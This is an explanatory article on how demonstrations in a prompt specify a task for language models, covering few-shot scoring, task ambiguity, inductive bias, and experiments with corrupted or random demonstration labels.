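# Specifying a task by example: how far demonstrations in a prompt determine what a language model does

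## How a few worked examples in a prompt set a task

A language model is a computer program that computes how likely each possible next token is, given the text so far. Tokens are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The surrounding software picks one token and adds it to the text, then the model runs again on the longer text. The text a user supplies is the prompt, and the text added to it is the completion.

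The probability of a whole passage follows from these single steps. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-2 in 2019, write it as a product over the tokens $s_1, \dots, s_n$:

$$p(s_1, \dots, s_n) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1, \dots, s_{i-1})$$

What the model computes depends on its weights, which are numbers set during training. Training runs the model over a very large body of text and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to raise the probability the model gives to the token that actually came next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens of text.

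A base model has been trained only to predict text. If asked for the French word for cheese, it may well produce a second question, because questions often come in lists. An instruction-tuned model has been trained further to carry out requests stated in words, and it will normally just answer. GPT-3 was a base model. Developers still train models in this order. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), on a family of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes prediction training on more than 32 trillion tokens, followed by a separate post-training stage.

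### A text whose continuation is the work

With a base model there is no channel for instructions apart from the text it continues. To get a translation out of it, one can write a text that a translation would naturally complete:

```
milk = lait
window = fenêtre
key = clé
cheese =
```

On its own, "cheese =" could be followed by many things, such as a price, a joke or a line of computer code. After three lines that each pair an English word with its French equivalent, most of those continuations become very improbable, because a list that has followed one pattern for three lines usually follows it for a fourth. The most probable next word is "fromage", and a model that predicts it has translated "cheese", although the prompt contains neither a request nor the word "French".

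This only works if something in training made "fromage" probable after "cheese" in such a place. Radford and colleagues searched GPT-2's training text, collected from web pages linked on Reddit, and found passages where a writer quotes a French phrase and then explains it in English, or complains about the word "perfume" and prefers "parfum". The text contained little French because they had deliberately filtered out pages in other languages. A language detector found about 10 megabytes of it in a collection of 40 gigabytes. They then gave GPT-2 a series of sentence pairs in the form "english = french", with the last translation left blank. It scored 5 BLEU into French and 11.5 into English (BLEU measures overlap with a human translation, on a scale to 100), while the best existing system trained without paired sentences scored 33.5 for French into English. GPT-2 translated poorly, but it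 could translate to some extent even though nobody had trained it to. Radford and colleagues speculated that ordinary text is full of tasks being carried out, and that a large enough model predicts such text better if it can carry out the tasks too.

After "fromage", a base model continues with a new line and a new pair, because that is how the list would continue. Radford and colleagues kept only the first sentence the model generated.

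### Notation and scoring

Each line of the list above is a demonstration, a worked example that consists of an input $x_i$ and the completion $y_i$ wanted for it. A prompt with $k$ demonstrations runs from $(x_1, y_1)$ to $(x_k, y_k)$ and ends with a new input $x$. The model's answer is the completion with the highest probability after all of that:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; P(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x)$$

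In the French list $k$ is 3, $x_1$ is "milk", $y_1$ is "lait" and $x$ is "cheese". An answer usually runs to several tokens, and its probability is again a product. If $C$ stands for everything to the left of the answer, Schulhoff, Ilie and colleagues (2024), in *The Prompt Report*, a survey of prompting methods, give in effect

$$P(y \mid C) = \prod_{t=1}^{|y|} P(y_t \mid C, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

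The weights do not appear in the formula because they stay constant. Replacing the French words with German ones changes only $C$, and the same weights then make "Käse" the likely answer. This is conditioning by example, which researchers call few-shot prompting or in-context learning. Because $C$ is a string of text, the model also conditions on the equals signs, the line breaks and the order of the pairs, whether or not the person who wrote the prompt considered them.

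For open-ended answers, nobody can compute the most probable answer exactly. GPT-2's vocabulary of 50,257 tokens allows about $3 \times 10^{23}$ answers of five tokens, so software uses approximations. Greedy decoding, which Radford and colleagues used for translation, takes the most probable token at each step. Beam search extends a few partial answers in parallel and picks the best at the end. Brown and colleagues used beam search with four partial answers.

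For multiple-choice questions, Brown and colleagues put demonstrations with their correct answers in the prompt, added the new question, and computed the probability the model assigned to each option as the continuation. One of their science questions asks what is most likely to give a person a fever, and the options include bacteria in the bloodstream and a leg muscle relaxing after exercise. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to write anything and no search is needed.

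Comparing phrases raises a problem of length, since every extra token multiplies in another number below one. Suppose one option is a single token with probability 0.2 and another is three tokens with probability 0.5 each. The longer option comes to 0.125 and loses, although the model found each of its tokens quite likely. For most tasks Brown and colleagues therefore compared likelihood per token. On three datasets they got better results from a different correction:

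$$\frac{P(\text{completion} \mid \text{context})}{P(\text{completion} \mid \text{"Answer: "})}$$

Some phrases are probable after the word "Answer" whatever the question was. Dividing a phrase's probability given the question by its probability after "Answer" alone corrects for this. For yes-or-no tasks, the options were named "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0 so that the names carried some meaning.

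Researchers still test base models in much this way. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) reports scores from prompts with five demonstrations, taking as the answer the letter from A to D to which the model assigns the highest probability. The length problem disappears because every answer is a single letter. The results table in *DeepSeek-V4* lists five demonstrations for most tests of knowledge, eight for grade-school arithmetic problems, and 25 for two sets of factual questions.

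Recent evidence suggests that such a score is not a direct measure of what the model has stored. *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs* (Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues, 2026) tested 95 models on ten multiple-choice datasets, both by prompting each model for the answer and by turning every option into a plain statement and checking which one the model found most probable. Small models often did better on the statements, but large models did far better when prompted, and prompting overtook the statements at a smaller size in instruction-tuned models than in base models. Scoring the options after the question, as Brown and colleagues had done, gave results that followed the prompted pattern. The prompts set the task by instruction, so the study did not test demonstrations, and another language model wrote the statements, which may have added quirks of wording. Still, the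 results suggest that $P(y \mid C)$ depends both on how much support the right answer has in the weights and on how well the model handles a question in that form.

### Zero-shot, one-shot, few-shot and fine-tuning

The vocabulary of the field comes largely from Brown and colleagues, who distinguished four ways of getting a model to do a task.

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights by training it further on a dataset made for the task, typically with thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. In the few-shot setting, the weights stay fixed and the prompt contains several demonstrations. Brown and colleagues usually used between 10 and 100, as many as fitted into GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens. By comparison, the training sequences in *DeepSeek-V4* run to a million tokens. One-shot means a single demonstration together with a description of the task in words. Brown and colleagues named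 it separately because people often give each other tasks this way, for instance when they hire workers online. Zero-shot means the description alone. They thought this was sometimes "unfairly hard", as with a request for a table of world records in the 200-metre dash, where a person would not know which columns to include either.

Older papers use "zero-shot" and "prompt" differently. Radford and colleagues called all their GPT-2 results zero-shot, including the translations that followed a list of example pairs, because no weights had changed. Brown and colleagues dropped that usage as ambiguous. They used "prompt" only for the last, unfinished line, whereas most later writers, including Schulhoff and colleagues, use it for the entire text given to the model.

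In 2020, fine-tuning gave the best results on most tests, but Brown and colleagues had three reasons to avoid it. First, it requires a large set of labelled examples for every new task, and these are laborious to collect when the possible tasks range from correcting grammar to criticising a short story. Second, a large model trained on a narrow dataset can pick up accidental regularities in it, then score well on test questions from the same source but do badly elsewhere. Third, people usually need only a sentence of instruction or a couple of examples to do a new task, and they can switch between tasks in the middle of a conversation.

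Brown and colleagues based their worry about accidental regularities on other people's work with other models. They did not fine-tune GPT-3, so their paper does not compare fine-tuning with prompting on the same weights. Their few-shot scores also drew on rather more labelled data than the prompts contained. For each test question, they picked demonstrations at random from the task's training set. More demonstrations usually helped, but not always, so where a separate development set existed they tried several values of $k$ on it and kept the best.

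### What GPT-3 scored on factual questions

Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 on three sets of factual questions without access to documents. Each few-shot prompt contained 64 demonstrations, with the question after "Q:" and the answer after "A:". The last column shows results for the strongest fine-tuned model they listed that also worked without documents, an 11-billion-weight version of Google's T5.

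| Percent correct | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot | Fine-tuned T5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 64.3 | 68.0 | 71.2 | 60.5 |
| WebQuestions | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 | 44.7 |
| Natural Questions | 14.6 | 23.0 | 29.9 | 36.6 |

Sixty-four demonstrations raised GPT-3's score by 6.9 points on TriviaQA and by 27.1 points on WebQuestions, where the score nearly tripled. The demonstrations were about other questions, so they can hardly have supplied the missing facts. GPT-3's weights must therefore already have held many of the WebQuestions answers, but without examples in the prompt the model did not give them, or did not give them in a form that was scored as correct.

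Brown and colleagues tentatively suggest that the questions in WebQuestions or the style of their answers were unlike GPT-3's training text, and that the demonstrations let the model adapt. They ran no experiment to separate the effect of the questions from that of the answer style, but their sample items make style a plausible part of the explanation. For a TriviaQA question about the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, the accepted answers include many spellings of Marcel Duchamp and even his pseudonym R. Mutt. For a Natural Questions item about who played Tess in a television series, the answer on file is the actress's full birth name with her dates of birth and death, followed by her stage name, a format that would be hard to guess without examples.

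In the same paper, Brown and colleagues observe that the benefit of demonstrations often grows with the size of the model. On WebQuestions, the benefit rises from 25.3 points at 13 billion weights to 27.1 at 175 billion, but on TriviaQA it falls from 15.7 points to 6.9. One possible explanation is that the largest model already produced trivia answers in an acceptable form without demonstrations, so adding them improved its score less.

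Demonstrations can make a task clear to a human reader and still not help the model do it. Given 32 demonstrations of a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, GPT-3 scored 49.4%, which is about chance. Brown and colleagues tried several other phrasings, and none produced a strong score. On a fill-in-the-blank test, GPT-3 did worse with one demonstration than with none.

These scores are now out of date. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (2025) reports 63% on TriviaQA and 47% on WebQuestions for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a model less than a twentieth the size of GPT-3, after only five demonstrations. *DeepSeek-V4* reports 85.6 on TriviaQA for its largest base model, also with five. Figures from different papers are only loosely comparable, but researchers clearly still use the method with models newer than GPT-3.

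### Learning a task or recognising one

"In-context learning" is an awkward name, since the model may not be learning anything. Schulhoff and colleagues call the word "learn" misleading because the examples may only specify a task that the model could already do. Brown and colleagues said from the start that their terms were neutral on whether the model learns, and they listed this uncertainty among the limitations of their work.

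"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" describes a range of ways a model might use the demonstrations in a prompt. At one end, the model picks out a familiar task because its training text contained demonstrations just like them. It might also recognise a familiar task in a new format, or adapt to a particular style of a general task such as answering questions. At the other end, it learns a new skill from the prompt. The paper suggests that which of these happens varies from task to task. The ability to translate must come from training, since a few example words could not teach a model French. Unscrambling letters and using an invented word seem more likely to be learned from the prompt.

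Accuracy alone doesn't show where a task falls in that range. With 64 demonstrations, GPT-3's accuracy on WebQuestions rose from 14.4 to 41.5. The same rise could occur whether GPT-3 learned from them how to answer such questions or only which of its existing ways of answering to use.

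## What a set of examples leaves undecided

A task specification is everything in a prompt from which a model has to work out what to do, whether demonstrations, an instruction in words, or both. *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models* (Tamkin, Handa and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an employee who wants a model to write commands that create storage areas, called buckets, on Amazon's cloud service. The employee puts two demonstrations in the prompt. Both happen to be for people with Japanese names, and both commands place the bucket in Amazon's region in Japan. The next request is for Margaret Richards. Her bucket might belong in Japan, if every bucket goes there, or somewhere else, if only buckets for people with Japanese names do.

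The intended task is the one the prompt's author has in mind, such as putting all buckets in the same region. The consistent tasks are all the rules that give the right output for both demonstrations, including matching the region to the name. The performed task is whatever rule describes the model's behaviour on new inputs. The demonstrations determine only which tasks are consistent. The author's intention is not in the prompt, and the performed task depends on the model as well as the prompt.

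In this test, text-davinci-002, an instruction-tuned version of GPT-3, sometimes kept the Japanese region and sometimes chose another. It chose another far more often for White American names than for Indian or Greek ones. After one more demonstration with a name of the same national origin, it handled other names of that origin almost perfectly. Tamkin and colleagues point out that an author could easily miss such an error in a long command with many settings.

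### Sixteen rules that fit four examples

In a small case, it is possible to count exactly how much a few examples leave open. Suppose a model has to mark messages as urgent or not urgent, and only three yes/no features of a message could matter: whether it comes from a customer, whether it has an attachment, and whether it mentions a deadline. The prompt contains the first four rows of this table as demonstrations. The last two columns show the answers that two different rules give.

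| Customer | Attachment | Deadline | Answer in the prompt | Rule 1: mentions a deadline | Rule 2: customer and attachment, or neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | urgent | urgent | urgent |
| yes | no | no | not urgent | not urgent | not urgent |
| no | yes | no | not urgent | not urgent | not urgent |
| no | no | yes | urgent | urgent | urgent |
| yes | yes | no | (none) | not urgent | urgent |
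| yes | no | yes | (none) | urgent | not urgent |
| no | yes | yes | (none) | urgent | not urgent |
| no | no | no | (none) | not urgent | urgent |

Both rules fit all four demonstrations, and they disagree on every other message.

Three yes/no features give $2^3 = 8$ possible inputs. A rule is a complete list of answers, one for each input, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Four distinct demonstrations fix four of the answers, which leaves $2^4 = 16$ rules. Any message not among the demonstrations is urgent under 8 of these rules and not urgent under the other 8, because either answer leaves three others free to vary ($2^3 = 8$). The examples alone therefore give no evidence for either answer on an unseen message.

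More examples do not break the tie. With $n$ yes/no features and $k$ distinct demonstrations, the number of consistent rules is

$$2^{\,2^n - k}$$

Each new demonstration halves the number of rules that fit the examples, but for any unseen message, half of the remaining rules give one answer and half give the other. After demonstrations of seven of the eight messages, two rules remain, and they give different answers for the last message.

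Most people who read the table would still pick the deadline rule at once. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) notes that many rules could explain the same few observations, yet people tend to converge systematically on explanations. Researchers call a learner's preference among rules that fit the data equally well its inductive bias. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) states that every learner, human or machine, needs such a bias to select a solution, and suggests that pretraining can supply one.

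A bias can exclude some rules entirely. If it allows only rules that use a single feature, the four demonstrations in the table leave only the deadline rule. A bias can also make some rules more probable than others before any examples are given. A language model's bias comes from training, and the other words in the prompt can shift it.

The choice of examples matters as well as their number. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, built prompts for a small purpose-trained model in which every demonstration was the pair (0, 0) with the answer 0. This example fits addition, subtraction and multiplication, and sixty-four copies of it do no more to distinguish them than one. The pair (3, 1) with the answer 4 would have fit only addition. Someone writing demonstrations can look for inputs for which likely misreadings give different answers, but this excludes only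 the misreadings they have thought of.

### Which reading a model takes

Researchers can measure a model's inductive bias by giving it demonstrations that fit two rules and then testing it on inputs where the rules disagree. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, did this with two versions of GPT-3, the base model davinci and the instruction-tuned text-davinci-002. One of their prompts contains eight positive film reviews labeled 1 and eight negative restaurant reviews labeled 0, so the labels could mark either sentiment or subject matter. A model that follows sentiment would label a positive restaurant review 1, while one that follows subject matter would label it 0.

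They scored each candidate feature $h$ by how often the model's answer $f(x)$ agreed with it on a set of test inputs $D$:

$$h\text{-accuracy} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \mathbb{1}[f(x) = h(x)]$$

The two features disagree on every test input, so their scores add up to 1, and a score of 0.5 means the model favors neither feature.

On reviews, text-davinci-002 answered by sentiment 97.3% of the time and davinci 89.3%, averaged over rival features such as length, capital letters and final punctuation. When the rival feature was whether a review concerned a film or a restaurant, text-davinci-002 still answered by sentiment in 92.4% of cases, but davinci did so in only 56.1%. On pairs of sentences where the usual task is to decide whether the first implies the second, davinci answered by the genre of the text in 88.5% of cases, while text-davinci-002 answered by implication in 65.9%. Neither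 model showed a clear overall preference on comments that might be toxic. The same sixteen demonstrations can therefore lead two models to perform different tasks. Si and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning may have exposed text-davinci-002 to similar tasks, though they did not trace the biases to training data.

In a further test, half of the demonstrations were changed so that only the rival feature fitted all sixteen. When that feature was subject matter, text-davinci-002 answered according to whether the text was about a film or a restaurant 99.3% of the time. With punctuation as the rival, it still answered by sentiment in 98.0% of cases, even though eight demonstrations contradicted sentiment and all sixteen agreed with the final exclamation mark or full stop. The base model moved further from sentiment, answering by it in 73.1% of cases.

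Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found an equally lopsided choice in more recent work, which centres on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Their prompts pair a list of numbers with one number from it:

```
[2, 5] → 2
[4, 3] → 4
```

The even number came first in each of the original demonstrations, so the rule could be to take the even number or to take the first one. On new lists, the model gave the even number 0% of the time. When the second demonstration was changed to `[3, 4] → 4`, which excludes the first-number rule, it gave the even number 94% of the time. The 0% was reported as a failure because the intended rule was to take the even number, but taking the first number fits the ambiguous examples just as well. The result measures how strongly the model was biased towards choosing by position.

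Another prompt from Yang and colleagues reads "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:". North Korea is both the maker and the country of the Hwasong-6, a missile. The intended answer was Dodge, the maker of the Bluesmobile, but the model answered "America". The first pair rules out the country task, since Apple is not a country, but the ambiguous second pair still pulled the answer towards that task. Yang and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads, which are components that carry information between positions in the text. The output of some heads can be decoded into words that describe the task, such as "city" for a question about capitals. Prompts that included the missile activated fewer and weaker heads for the producer task, and activated those for the country task more strongly. Yang and colleagues call these analyses exploratory.

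In both studies the model had a definite bias. AmbiBench, a benchmark built by Tamkin and colleagues, shows what happens when a model has little. Each of its sentences has two features that could decide between the answers X and Y. "The duck is in the canyon", for example, mentions both an animal and an outdoor place. When the two demonstrations did not show which feature mattered and the instruction did not name the category, people and many of the models scored about 50%, as the counting argument predicts. The exception was sentences that might contain a negation, such as "may not be". People scored 100% on these without an instruction pointing to the negation, so they must have shared a bias that the models lacked.

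They then gave models and people up to twenty randomly drawn demonstrations. After the first one, each further example has an even chance of separating the two features, so ten examples fail to separate them in only about one in 500 prompts. They compared the results with an ideal learner that guesses until the examples separate the candidates and answers perfectly from then on. All the models did considerably worse than this learner. The two best, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, did better than the paid participants, who may have been tired or distracted over twenty questions. The base model davinci did worse than curie, a base model with less than a twentieth as many weights, so size alone did not help.

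Tamkin and colleagues fine-tuned davinci on 272 ambiguous prompts from four of the six tasks, and it then caught up with text-davinci-002 on the other two. Fine-tuning on similar sentences in which only one feature varied brought no improvement. The test features never appeared in the fine-tuning data, so the model must have learned something more general, probably to use the examples to tell which of two features goes with the answer.

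### What words convey and what examples convey

An instruction can exclude most of the rules that a few demonstrations leave open. Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, observe that the phrase "translate French to English" covers every French phrase, whereas a list of pairs covers only the phrases in it. The instruction works without explaining how to translate because the model already connects those words with that task. An instruction can therefore be very short, but only if the task has a name or a short description that the model knows.

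They think examples work better than descriptions when the task needs an unusual format, or when the examples can be written in a better-developed language than a description of the task would need. The name-and-dates answer to the question about who played Tess has an unusual format. One example shows it exactly, while a description would take several sentences and might still leave out the punctuation.

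Examples in a prompt have a weakness that fine-tuning examples do not. The model reads them as one continuous text and may not treat them as separate cases. If the answers in three demonstrations run yes, no, yes, they also fit an alternating pattern, in which the fourth answer is "no" whatever the question. Counting rules about the order of answers, more rules fit the demonstrations than in the message example, where only the features of a message could matter.

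Reynolds and McDonell saw a related effect when they gave GPT-3 models French sentences to translate, in a simple layout with "French:" and "English:" as field names. The Curie model scored 33.3 BLEU with no demonstration, 27.6 with one and 33.4 with ten. They concluded from the outputs that the model had treated the single example as part of a continuing story, so that its content leaked into the next translation. When they reproduced the layout that Brown and colleagues had used, examples raised the score from 18.7 with none to 27.9 with ten, which was still below the simple layout's score with no examples. The demonstrations seem to have helped mostly where the rest of the prompt left the task unclear. They tested only one language pair and two models, to save time and money. They advise adding context that presents the examples as independent cases, or using many examples, and checking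 that a prompt is consistent with the wanted continuation and inconsistent with unwanted ones.

Si and colleagues compared words with examples more directly. Starting from the ambiguous prompts, they tried four ways of steering a model towards the less usual of the two features, such as a review's length rather than its sentiment. The first row of the table gives the average percentage of answers that followed the intended feature without steering, and the other rows give the change in percentage points.

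| Change to the prompt | davinci (base) | text-davinci-002 (instruction-tuned) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 30.5 |
| Instruction that describes the feature | −2.4 | +24.2 |
| Answer labels that name it, such as "short" and "long" | +15.6 | +24.4 |
| A stock explanation after each demonstration | +14.3 | +33.8 |
| Half the demonstrations changed so that only this feature fits | +18.6 | +21.1 |

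Examples that excluded the other reading worked best for the base model, and an instruction did not help it. For the instruction-tuned model, all three ways of using words did at least as well as those examples, including a stock explanation, which was a fixed sentence such as "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1." But words did not reliably overcome a strong bias either. The instruction-tuned model's best average was only about 64%, and its score on the punctuation feature never exceeded 50%.

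AmbiBench provides similar evidence. When Tamkin and colleagues accompanied the two ambiguous demonstrations with an instruction that named the deciding feature, people scored perfectly on five of the six tasks, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 came close. The other models, including davinci, did poorly. All these models date from 2022 or earlier, and instruction tuning has changed a great deal since then.

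Instructions and demonstrations also work partly through the same attention heads. In Yang and colleagues' study of 17 simple tasks, an average of 73% of the heads that represented a task were common to both kinds of prompt. Artificially activating these heads recovered between 10% and 90% of performance, depending on the task, so they are only part of the explanation.

Words and examples can also contradict each other. Tong and colleagues gave two of Alibaba's Qwen3 models arithmetic problems in which the demonstrations used a multiplication sign, although the correct answers came from addition. The models' confidence in the correct digits recovered with more demonstrations if they all used the same wrong sign, but stayed low and unstable if the signs varied. Consistent examples can evidently outweigh a symbol's usual meaning, at least for a task as familiar as addition.

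### Predicting the answers without stating the rule

The examples so far have been few or deliberately ambiguous, so a wrong answer could be due to the prompt. In *Beyond Prediction*, Liu, Wan and Liu (2026) ruled out this explanation by giving models enough examples to identify a rule uniquely. They asked for the rule itself as well as for predictions.

Each input in the study lists seven or eight features, each of which is low, medium or high, and the label is HELP or HURT. A rule might label an input HELP if the first feature is medium or high and the fifth is low or medium. The study used 48 such rules, each depending on at most four features. A third of the rules required every condition to hold, a third required at least one, and a third required at least some number $m$. The prompts contained 100 or 200 demonstrations, half of them with each label.

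To check that these demonstrations were enough, Liu and colleagues used a computer to test every rule of the permitted form. After 5 demonstrations, the median number of other rules that still fit ranged from 82 to 41,537, depending on the type of rule, and after 30 it was between 0 and 4. One hundred demonstrations left only the right rule in 47 of the 48 cases, and two hundred did so in all of them. This is possible only because the permitted family of rules is so narrow. Seven features with three levels give $3^7 = 2{,}187$ inputs. If every possible assignment of labels counted as a rule, 100 distinct demonstrations would leave the labels of the remaining 2,087 inputs undetermined.

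Liu and colleagues ran the test on four instruction-tuned models: Qwen2.5 72B, Llama 3.1 70B, Gemma 2 27B and Mistral Small 24B. In one version, the models labelled new inputs directly. In the other, the prompt told them how the rule's conditions combined, they wrote out the rule, and the researchers applied it to the same inputs. Direct predictions were right 67 to 83% of the time, depending on the model and the type of rule, while the written rules were right only 50 to 63% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The models listed nearly all of the seven or eight features in their rules, 6.6 to 7.5 on average, and never exactly the ones that mattered. When a model's direct prediction was right, its written rule gave the wrong answer 32 to 39% of the time.

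The models could mostly follow a rule when given the correct one in plain English, labelling 76 to 100% of inputs correctly. Part of the gap arises because labelling an input takes less evidence than identifying a rule, since several rules that fit the demonstrations may give that input the same label. For 82% of the test inputs, the demonstrations determined the answer before they determined the rule. A model could therefore predict fairly well from a partial grasp of the rule. But the prompt contained enough demonstrations to identify the rule, so a shortage of examples can't explain why the written rules were so poor. The direct predictions also fell well short of what the evidence allowed. Even 100 demonstrations determined 99.9% of the test answers for anyone who knew what form the rules took, though the prompt for direct predictions did not mention the form.

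Liu and colleagues then supplied parts of the rule. For rules that require every condition to hold, naming the relevant features raised the share recovered exactly from 0–6% to 19–84%, depending on the model. For the other two types, the models recovered no rules when given the features. Supplying the permitted levels without their features barely helped with any type. Given both features and levels, the models recovered 97–100% of the rules that require every condition.

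That last figure is less impressive than it looks, because the features and their levels are the entire rule, so the model only had to write down what it was given. For the rules with a threshold $m$, every model did well (81 to 100%) only when given all three parts, which again are the whole answer. A variation in which the supplied levels included one wrong level for each feature is more informative. Recovery of the rules that require every condition fell to between 31 and 97%, although the demonstrations contained enough evidence to expose the mistake. The models often seem to have relied on the description in the prompt without checking it against the examples.

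Asking the models to reason briefly first, or to criticise and correct their own rule, did not reliably help, but fine-tuning did. Liu and colleagues trained a much smaller model, Qwen2.5 7B, on 3,000 other rules of the threshold type. The share of new rules it recovered exactly rose from 0 to 96%, but its direct predictions fell to chance. When they mixed prediction examples into the training, it recovered 97% of the rules and predicted 98% of the labels, and it did almost as well on the two types of rule it had not been trained on. The demonstrations already contained the rule, but as with AmbiBench, the model needed training on the kind of rule to look for.

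The four models tested without fine-tuning are open models from 2024 and early 2025, far behind the strongest of 2026, so the percentages may be quite different for a current model that reasons at length. Other studies report similar gaps. Tamkin and colleagues gave text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 twenty demonstrations, then asked them to name the missing category. The models sometimes could, mainly for religious leaders and proper nouns, but they struggled to name categories that they had been applying well. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) found that a model sorted objects as accurately as people under rules built from words like "and", "or" and "not". When asked to state the rules, the model gave wordier ones than a Bayesian comparison model did, and they may not have matched its own sorting. *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?* (2025) reports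 that models are highly accurate when a simple invented world needs a single explanation, and significantly less accurate when the world has more structure and needs several.

This makes it risky for prompt writers to rely on a model's own account of the rule it has picked up. It is safer to test the model on inputs for which the plausible rules give different outputs. For the storage buckets, that would mean trying requests for people with Greek, Indian and American names before using the commands.

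## Which parts of the examples the model uses

The models in *Beyond Prediction* labelled new inputs better than the rules they wrote down would have done. A model could do this if it drew much of its answer from parts of the prompt other than the rule. In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) separate four things that demonstrations show: the mapping, or rule that pairs inputs with answers; the kind of input, such as film reviews or exam questions; the range of possible answers; and the layout, in which an answer follows each input.

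Min and colleagues wrote prompts that corrupted some of these and kept the others. The table shows their versions of one demonstration, taken from a financial news dataset in which the possible answers are positive, neutral and negative.

| Version | Input | Answer | What it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | Panostaja did not disclose the purchase price. | neutral | everything |
| Random answer labels | the same | negative | kind of input, range of answers, pairing |
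| Inputs from another source | Colour-printed lithograph. Very good condition. | neutral | range of answers, pairing |
| Random English words | the Panostaja sentence | wave | kind of input, pairing |
| No answers | the Panostaja sentence | (none) | kind of input |
| Answers only | (none) | positive | range of answers |

Every altered version of the examples loses the mapping from inputs to answers. Comparing the version with foreign inputs to the version with random answer labels therefore shows the effect of the kind of input, because the two differ only in their inputs.

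### Two ways of scoring an answer

The experiments covered 26 datasets. Sixteen were classification tasks, such as detecting hate speech or deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing, and ten were multiple-choice tests. Each prompt contained 16 demonstrations drawn at random from the task's training set. The six models had between 774 million and 175 billion weights: GPT-2 Large, GPT-J, two fairseq models, the base version of GPT-3, and MetaICL, a version of GPT-2 Large trained further on many tasks presented as demonstrations. GPT-3 and the larger fairseq model were tested on only six of the datasets because of cost.

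Min and colleagues used each model in two ways, and counted the results as twelve models. Direct scoring is the method described earlier, in which the answer comes last. Channel scoring turns every pair round, so that the answer comes first. The software then puts each candidate answer at the end of the prompt and measures how probable the new input is after it:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \; P(x \mid y_1, x_1, \dots, y_k, x_k, y)$$

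If a review complains about wooden acting, its words should be more probable after "negative" than after "positive". Bayes' theorem connects the two methods:

$$P(y \mid x) = \frac{P(x \mid y)\,P(y)}{P(x)}$$

The denominator in Bayes' rule is the same for every answer, so direct scoring and channel scoring would pick the same answer if all answers were equally likely beforehand and the model's probabilities were consistent with each other. In practice the probabilities are not consistent, and the two methods give different results. Direct scoring requires the model to assign the answer label a high probability as a continuation, while channel scoring only gives the model the label and has it predict the input.

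### What each change cost

Min and colleagues found that replacing correct answer labels with random ones lowered scores by 0 to 5 points, with average drops of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. MetaICL lost less than one point. The gap stayed small when they varied the number of demonstrations, and scores hardly rose after the first eight. They took this as a further hint that the mapping from inputs to labels mattered little, because a learner that depends on it should keep improving with more examples, whereas a few are enough to show the kind of input and the range of answers.

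"Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations" also tested prompts in which every demonstration had a wrong answer. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain from demonstrations in classification and all of it in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10 points but was still higher than with no demonstrations.

Replacing the task's own inputs with sentences from a collection of web news lowered scores by a further 3 to 16 points, except for MetaICL with direct scoring. On multiple-choice tests, GPT-J with direct scoring did worse with these sentences than with an empty prompt. Min and colleagues suggest that the task's own inputs make the prompt more like ordinary text, in which one passage usually resembles the next.

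Using random English words as answers lowered scores by 5 to 16 points with direct scoring but only 0 to 2 with channel scoring, and a few scores rose. This difference is expected, since only direct scoring requires the model to produce the label.

Removing either the answers or the inputs from the demonstrations left scores close to those without demonstrations, or below them. Replacing them with meaningless text worked much better than removing them. MetaICL with direct scoring kept 95% of its gain from demonstrations in classification when the prompt paired unrelated sentences with random answer labels. With channel scoring, MetaICL and GPT-J kept between 75 and 87% of their gains when real inputs had random English words as answers. Other changes can easily disturb the pairing too. When all 16 demonstrations repeated the test input itself, each time with a random label, scores were far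 below those of most other versions. The model may have treated the repeated sentence as part of the separator between examples.

### From small losses to an unused mapping

Min and colleagues concluded that the models hardly rely on the mapping from inputs to labels in the demonstrations. If learning means picking up that mapping, they wrote, their findings suggest that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt.

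1. If a model takes the mapping from the demonstrations, it should do worse once they no longer contain it.
2. Random answer labels remove the mapping.
3. With random answer labels, performance falls by only 0 to 5 points.
4. The model therefore takes little from the mapping in the prompt, and must have learned in training which answers go with which inputs.

The second step is only partly true. When a task has two possible answers, a random label is right half the time, so 16 randomly labeled demonstrations have eight correct labels on average. The prompts with every answer wrong are a stricter test, and GPT-J's classification scores fell on them.

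The first step has a harder problem, because random labels give a learner no reason to revise its prior. Suppose a learner is choosing between two rules for film reviews, the ordinary one and its reverse, and allows that one label in ten is a mistake. Of 16 demonstrations, eight fit the ordinary rule and eight fit the reverse. The probability of these labels is $0.9^8 \times 0.1^8$ under either rule, so the prior doesn't change. The learner uses every pair, but its answers are the same as if it had ignored them. If all 16 labels were wrong, the evidence would favour the reverse rule by a factor of $9^{16}$, or about $2 \times 10^{15}$. Individual prompts rarely split exactly in half, but on average random labels leave a strong prior in place whether or not the model uses the mapping. Consistently flipped labels are stronger evidence against the prior, and the next section describes how larger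 models respond to them.

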